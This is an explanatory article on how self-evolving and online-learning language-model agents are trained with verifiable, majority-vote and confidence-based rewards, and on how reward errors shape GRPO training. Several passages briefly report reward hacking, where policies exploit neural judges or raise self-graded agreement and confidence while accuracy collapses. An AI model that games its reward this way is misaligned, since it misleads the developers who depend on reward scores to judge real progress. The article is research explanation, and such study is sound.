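# Reliability of reward signals in self-evolving and online-learning AI agents

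## Learning from experience without an answer key

A self-evolving agent is an AI system that changes itself based on the results of its own attempts at tasks. Most current ones are built around a large language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The agent consists of that model plus the instructions, notes from earlier work, and tools, such as a web browser or code interpreter, that let it act. Ordinary agents stay fixed between releases, while engineers collect data, retrain the model and ship a new version. A self-evolving agent does part of that work itself, so it needs a way to determine which attempts went well.

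In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for calling an agent self-evolving. Its changes must come from its own experience, they must last, and it must have some means of exploring or starting to learn by itself. Following an instruction for one conversation doesn't count, because the change doesn't last. They treat full autonomy as an aspiration and count many partly autonomous systems as early forms.

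An agent can learn from experience without changing its network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Gao and colleagues list three other things that can change: the context (memory and prompts), the tools, and the architecture that connects the parts. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) makes nearly the same division, into model, memory, tools and workflow. A system called Mem0, for instance, leaves the weights unchanged, but extracts facts from recent dialogue and then adds, merges or deletes entries in a long-term store. Other agents write their own exercises. In the Self-Challenging Agent, one model alternates between inventing tasks with executable checks and trying to solve them, then trains on the successful attempts.

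The survey represents all of these with one function that takes the current agent, a record of what it did and a feedback signal, and returns a new agent. The feedback can come from the environment or from the agent itself, for example from its own confidence. If the feedback is wrong, the error goes into whatever part of the agent the function updates. A developer can find and delete a bad memory entry, but an error spread across the weights is much harder to locate, and the usual remedy is to go back to an earlier copy of the model.

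### Policies, rollouts and rewards

Weight changes of this sort mostly come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, gets a score, and shifts towards what scored well. The model being trained is called the *policy* and is written π_θ(y | x), the probability that a model with weights θ produces output y when given prompt x. One sampled attempt is a *rollout*. For a maths problem, the rollout is the whole written solution, and for an agent it can include tool calls and their results. The *reward* is the rollout's numerical score, often 1 or 0.

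A policy-gradient update turns rewards into weight changes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces it to a product of two parts:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)

The gradient on the right is the direction in weight space that makes this output more likely. The *advantage*, A, measures how much better the output did than some baseline, usually an average. A positive advantage makes the output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy, and it doesn't change their average direction as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled output.

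The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network of about the same size as the policy, which must learn to predict future reward at every token. This is expensive and hard to do well. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the second network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, now the usual choice in work on reasoning. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

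A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for a problem whose correct answer is 24. Three end in 24, four in 18 and one in 30. With an answer key, the three correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.77. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training reinforces even clumsy or mistaken steps in a solution that happens to end in 24.

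Two mechanisms discourage abrupt changes to the policy. GRPO uses PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to push an output's probability further in the desired direction once it has moved that way by more than a set fraction since sampling. Training usually also penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference copy of the model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

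The formula has side effects that matter when rewards are unreliable. If all eight rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. If only one of the eight gets a reward, its advantage rises to about +2.65, because the standard deviation in the denominator has shrunk. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division for this reason. The drawback is a weaker signal from hard problems where only one attempt succeeds, which may be the most useful problems. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a single mistaken reward as much as a correct one, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the rewarded answer is true.

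### Verifiable rewards and the usual yardsticks

In the example, a program could assign the rewards by comparing each final answer with the key. This is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a term that *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces to an open training recipe called Tülu 3. The program compares answers in mathematics and runs submitted code against test cases in coding.

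Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known demonstration, DeepSeek-R1, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They first trained a model called R1-Zero without giving it worked solutions to imitate. For each question they sampled 16 attempts and rewarded correct final answers, plus a small formatting requirement. They repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

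For reasoning tasks, they chose not to use a neural network as the judge because they had seen policies exploit such judges in long training runs. They later added rewards from a model of human preferences to improve general helpfulness, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure led to *reward hacking*, in which the policy scores well without doing the task well.

Accuracy figures like these come in several forms, and the eight rollouts above can illustrate them.

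- **pass@1** is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Researchers usually estimate it by averaging over many samples, so the example problem contributes 3/8.
- **pass@k** is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is correct. The example counts as a full success at k = 8.
- **maj@k** is the share of problems on which the most common answer among k attempts is correct. The example counts as a failure, since 18 beats 24 by four votes to three. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the same work, reports this measure under the name cons@64, for a consensus of 64 samples.

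Voting, or choosing the most common answer among several samples, often improves accuracy. Guo and colleagues used it to raise R1-Zero's score on the examination from 77.9% to 86.7%. But voting can help only on problems where the correct answer is already the most common one.

Three problem sets recur throughout this research, all from mathematics, where a program can easily compare final answers. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from a larger collection of competition questions. AMC is a set from the American Mathematics Competitions for school students, and AIME, the examination mentioned above, is the harder round that follows them. MATH-500 no longer separates strong models, since the finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on it, but it can still show improvement in the small models that academic groups can afford to train. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a popular choice, starts at 32.7%. One year's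 AIME contains only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points, and small differences between methods mean little.

### Where answer keys run short

RLVR removed the need for worked solutions but still requires final answers. The most obvious difficulty is that getting a trusted label for every training problem is expensive, which is the starting point of *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026). *DE-Venus* (2026) adds that unlabelled questions, even when cheap and plentiful, provide no verifiable reward on their own.

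More money would not solve the shortage of reliable answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that a model improves by training on harder material, and that fewer people can supply reliable answers as the model nears or passes expert skill in a field.

Recent audits have already found many errors in expert-written tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from academic specialists. Of the 98 questions that ended in a rejection, the auditors attributed 86 to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grading software and only 8 to the model. Removing the 86 faulty questions raised the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol over four attempts from 47.28% to 78.66%. Some of that rise was automatic because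 the audit removed questions that the model had been failing, so the count of errors is more informative. The audit also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in a separate expert-written set on condensed matter theory. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a project to correct Humanity's Last Exam, cites an estimate that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

These are test sets, but the same specialists would have to write the answer keys for training sets. If a question had a wrong key, GRPO would push the policy away from the right answer as efficiently as it normally pushes the policy towards it.

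### Training without the key

The alternative is to estimate the reward. He et al. call this unsupervised RLVR. The task still has a definite correct answer, but the training signal comes from a proxy that needs no human effort. They distinguish *intrinsic* rewards, which are computed from the policy's own outputs or probabilities, from *external* rewards, which come from a source outside the policy, such as the result of running a program or a proof checker.

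Researchers have tried such rewards in three rather different settings, and a result from one may not carry over to another.

The first is training on a large unlabelled set in the hope of general improvement. In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, and tested it on AIME and AMC. The reward must therefore be good enough across thousands of problems for the model to improve on new ones.

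In *test-time training*, the model trains on the problems it has to solve. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to each benchmark separately, without its answers, and then measured accuracy on the same questions. They went through AIME 80 times and the much larger MATH-500 ten times. Training without the answers is not cheating, but it adapts the model to one small set of questions, so the resulting score is not directly comparable with that of a model that has not trained on those questions.

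Continual learning in deployment has no fixed problem set. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, contrast it with what they call "train-then-fix", where developers freeze a policy on release and retrain it once performance has slipped. They argue that the world is too large and changeable for any finite training phase, so wherever a usable reward keeps arriving after release, the best agents will keep learning from it. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests code as programmers type. It handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether users accept its suggestions. The method needs fresh data from the current policy, so each cycle of release, data collection and update takes only an hour and a half to two hours.

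The reward in that last case comes from outside the model, but it measures whether a programmer pressed a key to accept the code, and a programmer may accept code that contains a bug. Deployment also differs in that the agent's behaviour affects what it encounters next. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that changes its users' tastes and then learns from the changed tastes.

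### Higher reward, same mistakes

Without an answer key, a common substitute is the majority-vote reward, which treats the most frequent answer as correct. This can reinforce a wrong answer, as it does in the eight rollouts from before, where the most frequent answer is 18. Four rollouts get a reward of 1 and four get 0, so the advantages are exactly +1 for every 18 and −1 for everything else, including the three correct solutions. If the updates continue in this direction, the policy ends up answering 18 every time. Its average reward on the problem rises from 0.5 to 1, while its pass@1 falls from 3/8 to zero.

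An agent that grades itself can raise its reward without becoming more correct. Agreement and confidence tend to accompany correct answers, which is why researchers have tried them as rewards. But a policy can increase either one by making its errors more uniform as well as by solving more problems. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats finding a score that is easier to obtain as only part of the task. The other part is ensuring that the improvement remains real when people can no longer check all of the agent's experience.

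When He and colleagues trained on DAPO-17k with a majority-vote reward, it at first worked as well as training with the true answers, and at times slightly better. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy on the test problems fell, a failure known as collapse. The training reward alone would not have revealed this. They could detect it because DAPO-17k and the test sets have answer keys, which they kept out of the reward and used only for measurement.

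## Agreement and confidence as rewards

A policy's own outputs provide two kinds of evidence about which rollouts are correct: agreement and confidence. If many separate attempts at a problem end in the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right. Confidence can be computed from the probabilities the policy gave to tokens as it wrote. He et al. call rewards based on agreement ensemble-based and those based on confidence certainty-based. An agreement reward requires several rollouts and a way to compare their answers, while a confidence reward can score a single rollout, even one that has no short final answer.

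### Voting on the answer

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, is the best-known use of agreement. For each problem, Zuo and colleagues take five steps:

1. Sample 64 rollouts from the current policy.
2. Extract the final answer from each rollout and ignore the working.
3. Count the answers and take the most common one as the pseudo-label.
4. Give a reward of 1 to every rollout that ends in the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest.
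5. Keep 32 of the 64 rollouts and use their rewards in a GRPO update.

In the notation of *SelectTTRL* (2026), a later method that keeps this rule and changes only which questions the policy trains on, the vote and the reward are

ŷ = argmax_a Σ_j 1[f(y_j) = a]

r(y) = 1[f(y) = ŷ]

Here f extracts the answer from a rollout and puts it in a standard form, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer in the vote. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

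Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that "majority" voting is really plurality voting, since the winning answer needs more votes than any other but not more than half. An answer with 5 votes out of 64 can become the pseudo-label if no other answer gets more than 4. If every answer is different, the pseudo-code published by Zuo and colleagues chooses the one it counted first.

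When a problem is repeated, the updated policy produces new rollouts and a new vote, so the pseudo-label can change. Older self-training methods collected the majority answers once and then trained the model to imitate the solutions that led to them, which made the original model's voting accuracy a natural ceiling. Zuo and colleagues found that TTRL could exceed it. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the AMC problems, its final pass@1 was more than 20 points above its initial maj@16.

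The main result, from April 2025, was that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, averaged over 16 attempts per question. Training used 64 rollouts for each of the 30 questions over 80 passes, or about 154,000 attempted solutions. The model's average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. On MATH-500, its learning curve came close to that of a copy trained with the true answers.

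Mehrish and Vascon (2026) replicated the AIME result in *CoRE*. They ran TTRL on the same model with three different random seeds, and its score rose from 6.7% to 41.1% on average. In both studies, however, the model got slightly worse on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, falling from 29.1% to 27.7% in Zuo and colleagues' study. Most of the other models that Zuo and colleagues tested improved on GPQA, so the multiple-choice format alone can't explain the drop.

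### Wrong labels, right rewards

TTRL can work on AIME even though the model solves only an eighth of the problems and often votes for a wrong answer, because a wrong label doesn't make every reward wrong.

Suppose a policy produces ten rollouts for a problem. Three share a wrong answer, one is correct, and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The shared wrong answer wins the vote and becomes the pseudo-label. The three rollouts that match it wrongly get a reward of 1, and the correct rollout wrongly gets 0. The other six get 0, as they would with an answer key, so six of the ten rewards are still right.

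*Label accuracy* is the share of problems whose pseudo-label is correct, and *reward accuracy* is the share of rollouts whose reward equals the gold reward. On this problem they are 0% and 60%. If the label is correct and the program compares answers properly, every reward is correct too. If the label is wrong, the errors are the rollouts that match it plus the rollouts that are actually correct:

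reward accuracy = 1 − (share with the false majority answer) − (share with the correct answer)

Zuo and colleagues call the correct zeros a "lucky hit" and measured how common they were. Early in the AIME run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only about 37% of the pseudo-labels (roughly 11 of the 30) were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The untrained model's most frequent answer made up 16.6% of its outputs on average. A reward can be wrong only if the label is wrong, so all the reward errors fell on the 63% of problems with wrong labels, where about one in eight rewards was wrong. Later in training, label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

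Zuo and colleagues conclude that a weaker model can get more accurate rewards because it makes more mistakes and scatters them more widely. This is true, but accurate rewards aren't necessarily useful for training. In the ten-rollout example, giving every rollout a reward of 0 would be right nine times out of ten, and the policy would learn nothing from it. On AIME, about 13% of the model's attempts were correct at the start, so all-zero rewards would have been about 87% accurate, only about five points below the 92% for the actual rewards. This comparison is rough because the 13% comes from less random sampling than the training used.

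The advantages in the ten-rollout example show what the average hides:

| Rollouts | Advantage with the vote | Advantage with an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Three with the shared wrong answer | +1.53 | −0.33 |
| One correct | −0.65 | +3.00 |
| Six scattered wrong answers | −0.65 | −0.33 |

The vote correctly makes the six scattered answers less likely. All of its positive reinforcement, however, goes to a wrong answer.

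Reward accuracy also depends on the errors being scattered. In the earlier example, four of the eight rollouts ended in 18, three in 24 (the correct answer) and one in 30. Voting picks 18, so only the rollout ending in 30 gets the right reward, and reward accuracy is one in eight. Mehrish and Vascon identify concentrated errors like these as the case where voting fails.

### Confidence within a rollout

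A language model samples each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Here p_t(v) is the probability of token v at step t, T is the number of tokens in the rollout and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If nearly all the probability is on one token, the model is confident at that step. Confidence rewards differ in how they measure confidence at each step and how they combine these measurements across the rollout.

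**Self-certainty** measures how far each distribution is from uniform, where every token would be equally likely. Zhao and colleagues use it as the only reward in a method called Intuitor:

r(x, y) = (1/T) Σ_t KL(U ‖ p_t) = −(1/(T·|V|)) Σ_t Σ_v log(|V| · p_t(v))

U is the uniform distribution. The score is zero when the policy has no preference at all and rises as it rules tokens out.

**Token-level entropy** is a standard measure of uncertainty. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward its negative, so that lower uncertainty earns more. They call the method RENT:

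r(x, y) = −(1/T) Σ_t H(p_t), where H(p_t) = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

**Sequence probability** is the probability of the exact text the policy wrote. *Confidence Is All You Need* (2025) introduced a method of this type called RLSC, which He and colleagues write as

r(x, y) = Π_t p_t(y_t)

Each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below one, so the reward falls sharply as a solution gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 100-token solution scores about 0.37 and a 1,000-token solution about 0.00004. Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens, T, removes the length penalty and gives the average log-probability of the generated tokens. EM-RL, a method that the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, uses either this average or token-level entropy as its reward.

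These formulas can disagree about which of two distributions is more confident. Take a vocabulary of only four tokens and two possible distributions for the next one:

| Score for one step | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 0.43 | 1.27 |
| Negative entropy | −0.94 | −0.79 |
| Log-probability of the likeliest token | −0.36 | −0.71 |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 0.60 | 0 |

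On the right, the policy gives two tokens almost no probability and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Self-certainty and negative entropy are higher for that distribution, while the remaining two scores are higher for the one on the left, where one token is clearly the most likely. The gap is the basis of another reward, probability disparity. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* that self-certainty, entropy and the gap depend only on the distribution at each step, whereas sequence probability depends on which token is sampled.

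A developer can train with any of these scores by using it as the reward in GRPO's advantage formula. If eight rollouts all end in 24, the majority-vote reward is 1 for each, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Their self-certainty scores will still differ slightly, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even tiny differences become full-sized advantages. A confidence reward therefore keeps changing the policy after its answers agree.

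In early tests, confidence rewards did about as well as votes. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition problems, with seven rollouts for each, and tested it on MATH-500. Training with either true answers or votes raised its score from 54.4% to 63.6%, and training with self-certainty raised it to 61.2%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, self-certainty raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, although the model had trained only on mathematics, while true answers and votes produced no gain. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewarding the whole solution and not just its final answer.

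Prabhudesai and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mostly by training on the test questions without answers. Averaged over five benchmarks, the untrained model scored about 50%, TTRL 55.9%, Intuitor 55.5% and RENT 57.7%. Most of RENT's lead comes from AIME, where it scored 27.0% against Intuitor's 20.0%, a difference of about two problems. Training with rewards assigned by coin toss reached 52.8%, so some of the improvement did not depend on measuring confidence. The rest of the improvement is evidence that the methods' rewards carry some information about correctness. Much of that information seems to be near the end of a solution, since confidence in the last few tokens, especially those of the final answer, was most closely related to accuracy, and confidence in the early tokens had little relation to it.

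### Answers that do not match exactly

Voting works well in mathematics because a program can usually compare the final answers from two attempts at a problem. Many questions don't have answers that are this easy to compare. If one rollout concludes that "the pressure doubles" and another that "the pressure rises by a factor of two", exact matching treats them as different answers.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, deal with this by *semantic clustering*, which groups answers by meaning. Their method, EMPO, samples a group of G rollouts and merges two of them into one cluster if each final answer implies the other. The reward of a rollout is its cluster's share of the group:

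r_i = |c(y_i)| / G

where |c(y_i)| is the number of rollouts in the same cluster as rollout i. For mathematics, text-matching rules are enough to form the clusters. For free-form questions, Zhang and colleagues use a separate language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which compares the final answers and ignores the reasoning.

This is softer than a majority vote because an answer with some support gets some reward. In the eight-rollout example, the answers 18, 24 and 30 get rewards of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, which GRPO normalizes to advantages of about +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. Clustering still favours the wrong answer, 18, but it penalizes the correct answer, 24, much less than the majority-vote reward did, which gave it an advantage of −1.

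Zhang and colleagues also leave out questions whose answers are extremely scattered or already almost unanimous. They measure the spread by *semantic entropy*, which applies the standard entropy formula to each cluster's share of the answers. When answers are very scattered, the most common one is unlikely to be trustworthy, and further training on questions with near-unanimous answers risks making the model overconfident.

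Training Qwen2.5-7B with EMPO on 18,000 questions from physics, economics and other fields raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, from 32.1% to 50.1%. Training with reference answers raised it to 54.5%. However, the untrained model reached 46.8% when its prompt included five worked examples, so much of the rise may reflect learning how to respond to the test. The larger 14B model gives better evidence for EMPO, since it reached 58.8% with EMPO training but only 51.4% with worked examples.

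The clustering model judges whether two answers are the same, not whether either is true, so Zhang and colleagues argue that the method remains unsupervised. The model's mistakes can still change the reward. If it merges two different wrong answers, their combined count may exceed that of the correct answer.

Agreement is even harder to judge for program code. Two correct programs can use different variable names, data structures and algorithms, and share almost no lines. Comparing rollouts as text therefore puts nearly every one in its own cluster. All the EMPO rewards are then equal and the policy learns nothing. The outcome is worse under TTRL's rule, because the label goes to an arbitrary rollout. Programs with similar text can also behave differently, since a single wrong comparison sign can make a program fail. Jin and colleagues conclude that agreement between programs is difficult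 to define without running them, so they tested only confidence rewards. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, these did well at first. The best, token-level entropy, peaked at 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 steps but fell below that level as training continued. Rewards from real test cases gave 15.4% at step 100.

### The assumption behind all of them

These rewards all assume that agreement or confidence correlates with correctness. Voting assumes that separate attempts are more likely to agree on the correct answer than on any one wrong answer. Self-certainty and token-level entropy assume that the policy's next-token distributions are more concentrated in correct solutions than in wrong ones. Sequence probability assumes that the texts to which the policy assigns the highest probability are also the most likely to be correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* gives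 two conditions for rewarding low entropy to be informative. The policy must already give useful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems at hand. Without these conditions, training only concentrates more probability on the outputs that were already most likely.

GRPO compares rollouts for the same problem, so confidence is useful as a reward only if it correlates with correctness among those rollouts. Zhao and colleagues motivate their reward partly by the observation that language models are less confident on unfamiliar tasks, which is a difference between problems. A policy that is confident and correct on easy problems but unsure and wrong on hard ones would show a strong overall correlation between confidence and correctness, yet its confidence could still give no indication of which of eight attempts at a hard problem is best.

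Some direct evidence links confidence to correctness. *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (Tang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap between the two most likely tokens was larger and steadier in correct responses than in incorrect ones. But training can weaken the link. Jin and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each LiveCodeBench problem from two trained policies. Confidence separated correct from incorrect programs better in the policy trained on real test cases than in the one trained on self-certainty. Training on self-certainty had raised confidence in both correct and incorrect programs, which made the score less informative than before.

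The link also seems to depend on the policy's prior knowledge. Zuo and colleagues ran TTRL separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the starting scores, which were nearly the same. Zuo and colleagues attribute it to the model's lack of prior knowledge about the harder problems.

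Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the voting errors that more sampling can correct from those it can't. Suppose the correct answer is 24, and a policy answers 24 in 40% of its rollouts and 18 in 35%. A vote among eight rollouts will often go to 18 by chance, and a larger sample makes that less likely. If the percentages are swapped, the policy's most frequent answer is wrong, and a larger sample makes the vote more likely to choose it. They conclude that this second kind of error is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, since the votes look the same in both cases.

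## How reward errors differ: rate, direction and pattern

A false positive is a wrong output that gets a reward, and a false negative is a correct output that doesn't. A single accuracy figure mixes the two, which is why all-zero rewards could look accurate on AIME while missing every correct answer. Two rates keep the errors apart:

false-positive rate (FPR) = P(reward = 1 | output is wrong)

false-negative rate (FNR) = P(reward = 0 | output is correct)

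*Youden's J*, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, combines them:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A verifier's J is the rate at which it rewards correct outputs minus the rate at which it rewards wrong ones. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and −1 for one that is always wrong. It is 0 for a verifier that gives every output the same reward, whether 0 or 1.

Different kinds of verifiers tend to err in different directions. In a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi report that programs for comparing maths answers rarely accept a wrong answer but reject about 7–14% of correct ones, often because of unexpected notation. Test suites for code mostly err by accepting wrong programs, and language models acting as judges also tend to err in that direction.

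### Why the sign of J matters

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does when its rewards contain errors. Take a single problem, and let p be the probability that the policy's output is wrong. If the verifier's errors depend only on whether an output is correct, the mean reward q and its standard deviation σ are

q = (1 − FNR) − J·p

σ = √(q(1 − q))

Putting these into GRPO's advantage formula gives the average advantage of each kind of output:

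correct outputs: J·p / σ

wrong outputs: −J·(1 − p) / σ

The gap between them is J/σ. Since σ is positive, correct outputs have the higher average advantage exactly when J is positive. GRPO moves probability towards outputs with higher advantages, so p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

where t counts training steps and η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) comes from the average policy gradient, and the other from converting a change in the policy's internal score for an output into a change in probability. Both are largest when the policy is right half the time.

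If J is above 0, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns. If J is 0, the policy only drifts randomly because of sampling. If J is below 0, p rises towards 1 and the policy loses abilities it had. When J is positive, the amount of error affects how fast the policy learns, but p still falls towards 0. Rad and colleagues estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with perfect rewards.

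The equation assumes small updates, rollouts from the current policy, and a group large enough for averages to be reliable. The policy must already solve the problem sometimes, because at p = 1 nothing changes. All wrong outputs must be equally likely to be rewarded, and all correct outputs equally likely to go unrewarded. The equation also treats each problem separately. If a problem has many distinct right and wrong answers, the full equation has another positive factor, which affects the speed of change but not its direction.

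With a KL penalty, p settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a smaller J leaves more wrong answers at that point. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, independently derived the same factor J and proved that, with this penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy as well as the speed of learning. When they trained Qwen3-0.6B on grade-school maths problems with Dr. GRPO, it reached 74.3% with correct rewards, 69.4% at J = 0.7 and 48.4% at J = 0.1. Gupta and Joshi suspect that part of this loss comes from training without clipping, since restoring clipping in a short test raised the result with noisy rewards by about 6 points.

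### The test on code

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python on 10,239 problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They ran the programs against tests, then randomly flipped the results at chosen rates. After two passes through the data, they measured accuracy on 594 other problems using the original tests, averaging five runs per setting. The untrained model scored about 12.8%.

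| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

Accuracy rose with every positive J, barely changed when J was zero, and fell almost to nothing at −0.1. The drop at −0.1 is surprisingly steep for such a small negative value. It may have happened because a failing policy writes longer outputs. The training software gave no reward to outputs that ran past the length limit, so longer outputs would have lowered J further. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training would eventually catch up with clean training.

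At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The σ in the equation may explain why. When 87% of outputs are wrong, a verifier that misses 70% of the correct ones rewards fewer than 4% of rollouts, so σ is about 0.19. A verifier that accepts 70% of the wrong ones rewards about 74% of rollouts, so σ is about 0.44. The gap J/σ is therefore 2.3 times as large with false negatives as with false positives. In groups of eight rollouts, the same calculation makes the gap only about 25% larger with false negatives, because most groups then contain no reward.

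Rad and colleagues point instead to how fast the last wrong answers disappear, but in that part of their theory false positives do less harm than false negatives. Late in training, p falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives but only to 1/t with them. Which kind of error is more harmful may therefore depend on how good the policy already is.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a smaller comparison with the same ordering as the code test. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% over six benchmarks with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives.

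### J for a false majority

J can also describe the majority-vote reward on a single problem. In the earlier example of ten rollouts, three shared a wrong answer, one was correct and six gave other wrong answers. The vote rewarded none of the correct rollouts and three of the nine wrong ones:

J = 0/1 − 3/9 = −1/3

The reward was misleading on that problem even though 60% of the individual rewards were right. If all the rewards had been correct and 40% were then flipped at random, accuracy would also have been 60%, but J would have been +0.2 and the policy would have tended to improve.

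J is 1 when the majority vote is right and always negative when it is wrong, because no correct rollout can match a wrong label. Training on votes therefore combines perfect rewards on some problems with misleading rewards on others, and an average can hide this. Suppose a second problem has eight correct rollouts and two wrong ones, and the vote picks the correct answer. Across both problems, 8 of 9 correct rollouts and 3 of 11 wrong ones get a reward, so the pooled J is 0.62. The equation still predicts that the policy will get worse at the first problem. It leaves out any influence of one problem's updates on another. That influence depends partly on error coherence, the degree to which reward errors on different problems push the parameters in the same direction.

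*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that GRPO's normalization makes weakly supported labels especially risky. If a fraction f of the rollouts gets a reward, each rewarded rollout has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), which is about +3.4 when the winning answer gets five of 64 votes.

### Random errors and lasting ones

J describes random errors well. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. The probability of a systematic error also depends on the problem or on other features of the output. For example, a verifier might accept any program that handles positive numbers, or reject any answer in an unusual format. With systematic errors, the false-positive and false-negative rates can change as training changes the policy's outputs.

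Even random errors that occur at the same rate can have different effects. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks and corrupted the test results in several ways. In one version, they reversed the results for a whole group of rollouts with probability ε. This turns every advantage A in the group into −A, so the average advantage is (1 − 2ε)A. At ε = 0.2, the average advantage keeps the correct sign but is 60% of its original size.

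The model's average test score after clean training was 0.890. It stayed within one percentage point of that when rewards were reversed in up to 20% of groups, although the uncertainty at 20% allows for a loss of almost three points. The score was two points lower at 30% and fell substantially from 40% onwards. Reversing the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts gave a final score of 0.863, compared with 0.883 for 10% of groups, but the lower figure comes from only two runs. The average reward for any given output is the same in both cases, but reversing a few rollouts within a group also changes the mean and standard deviation that GRPO uses for all the others.

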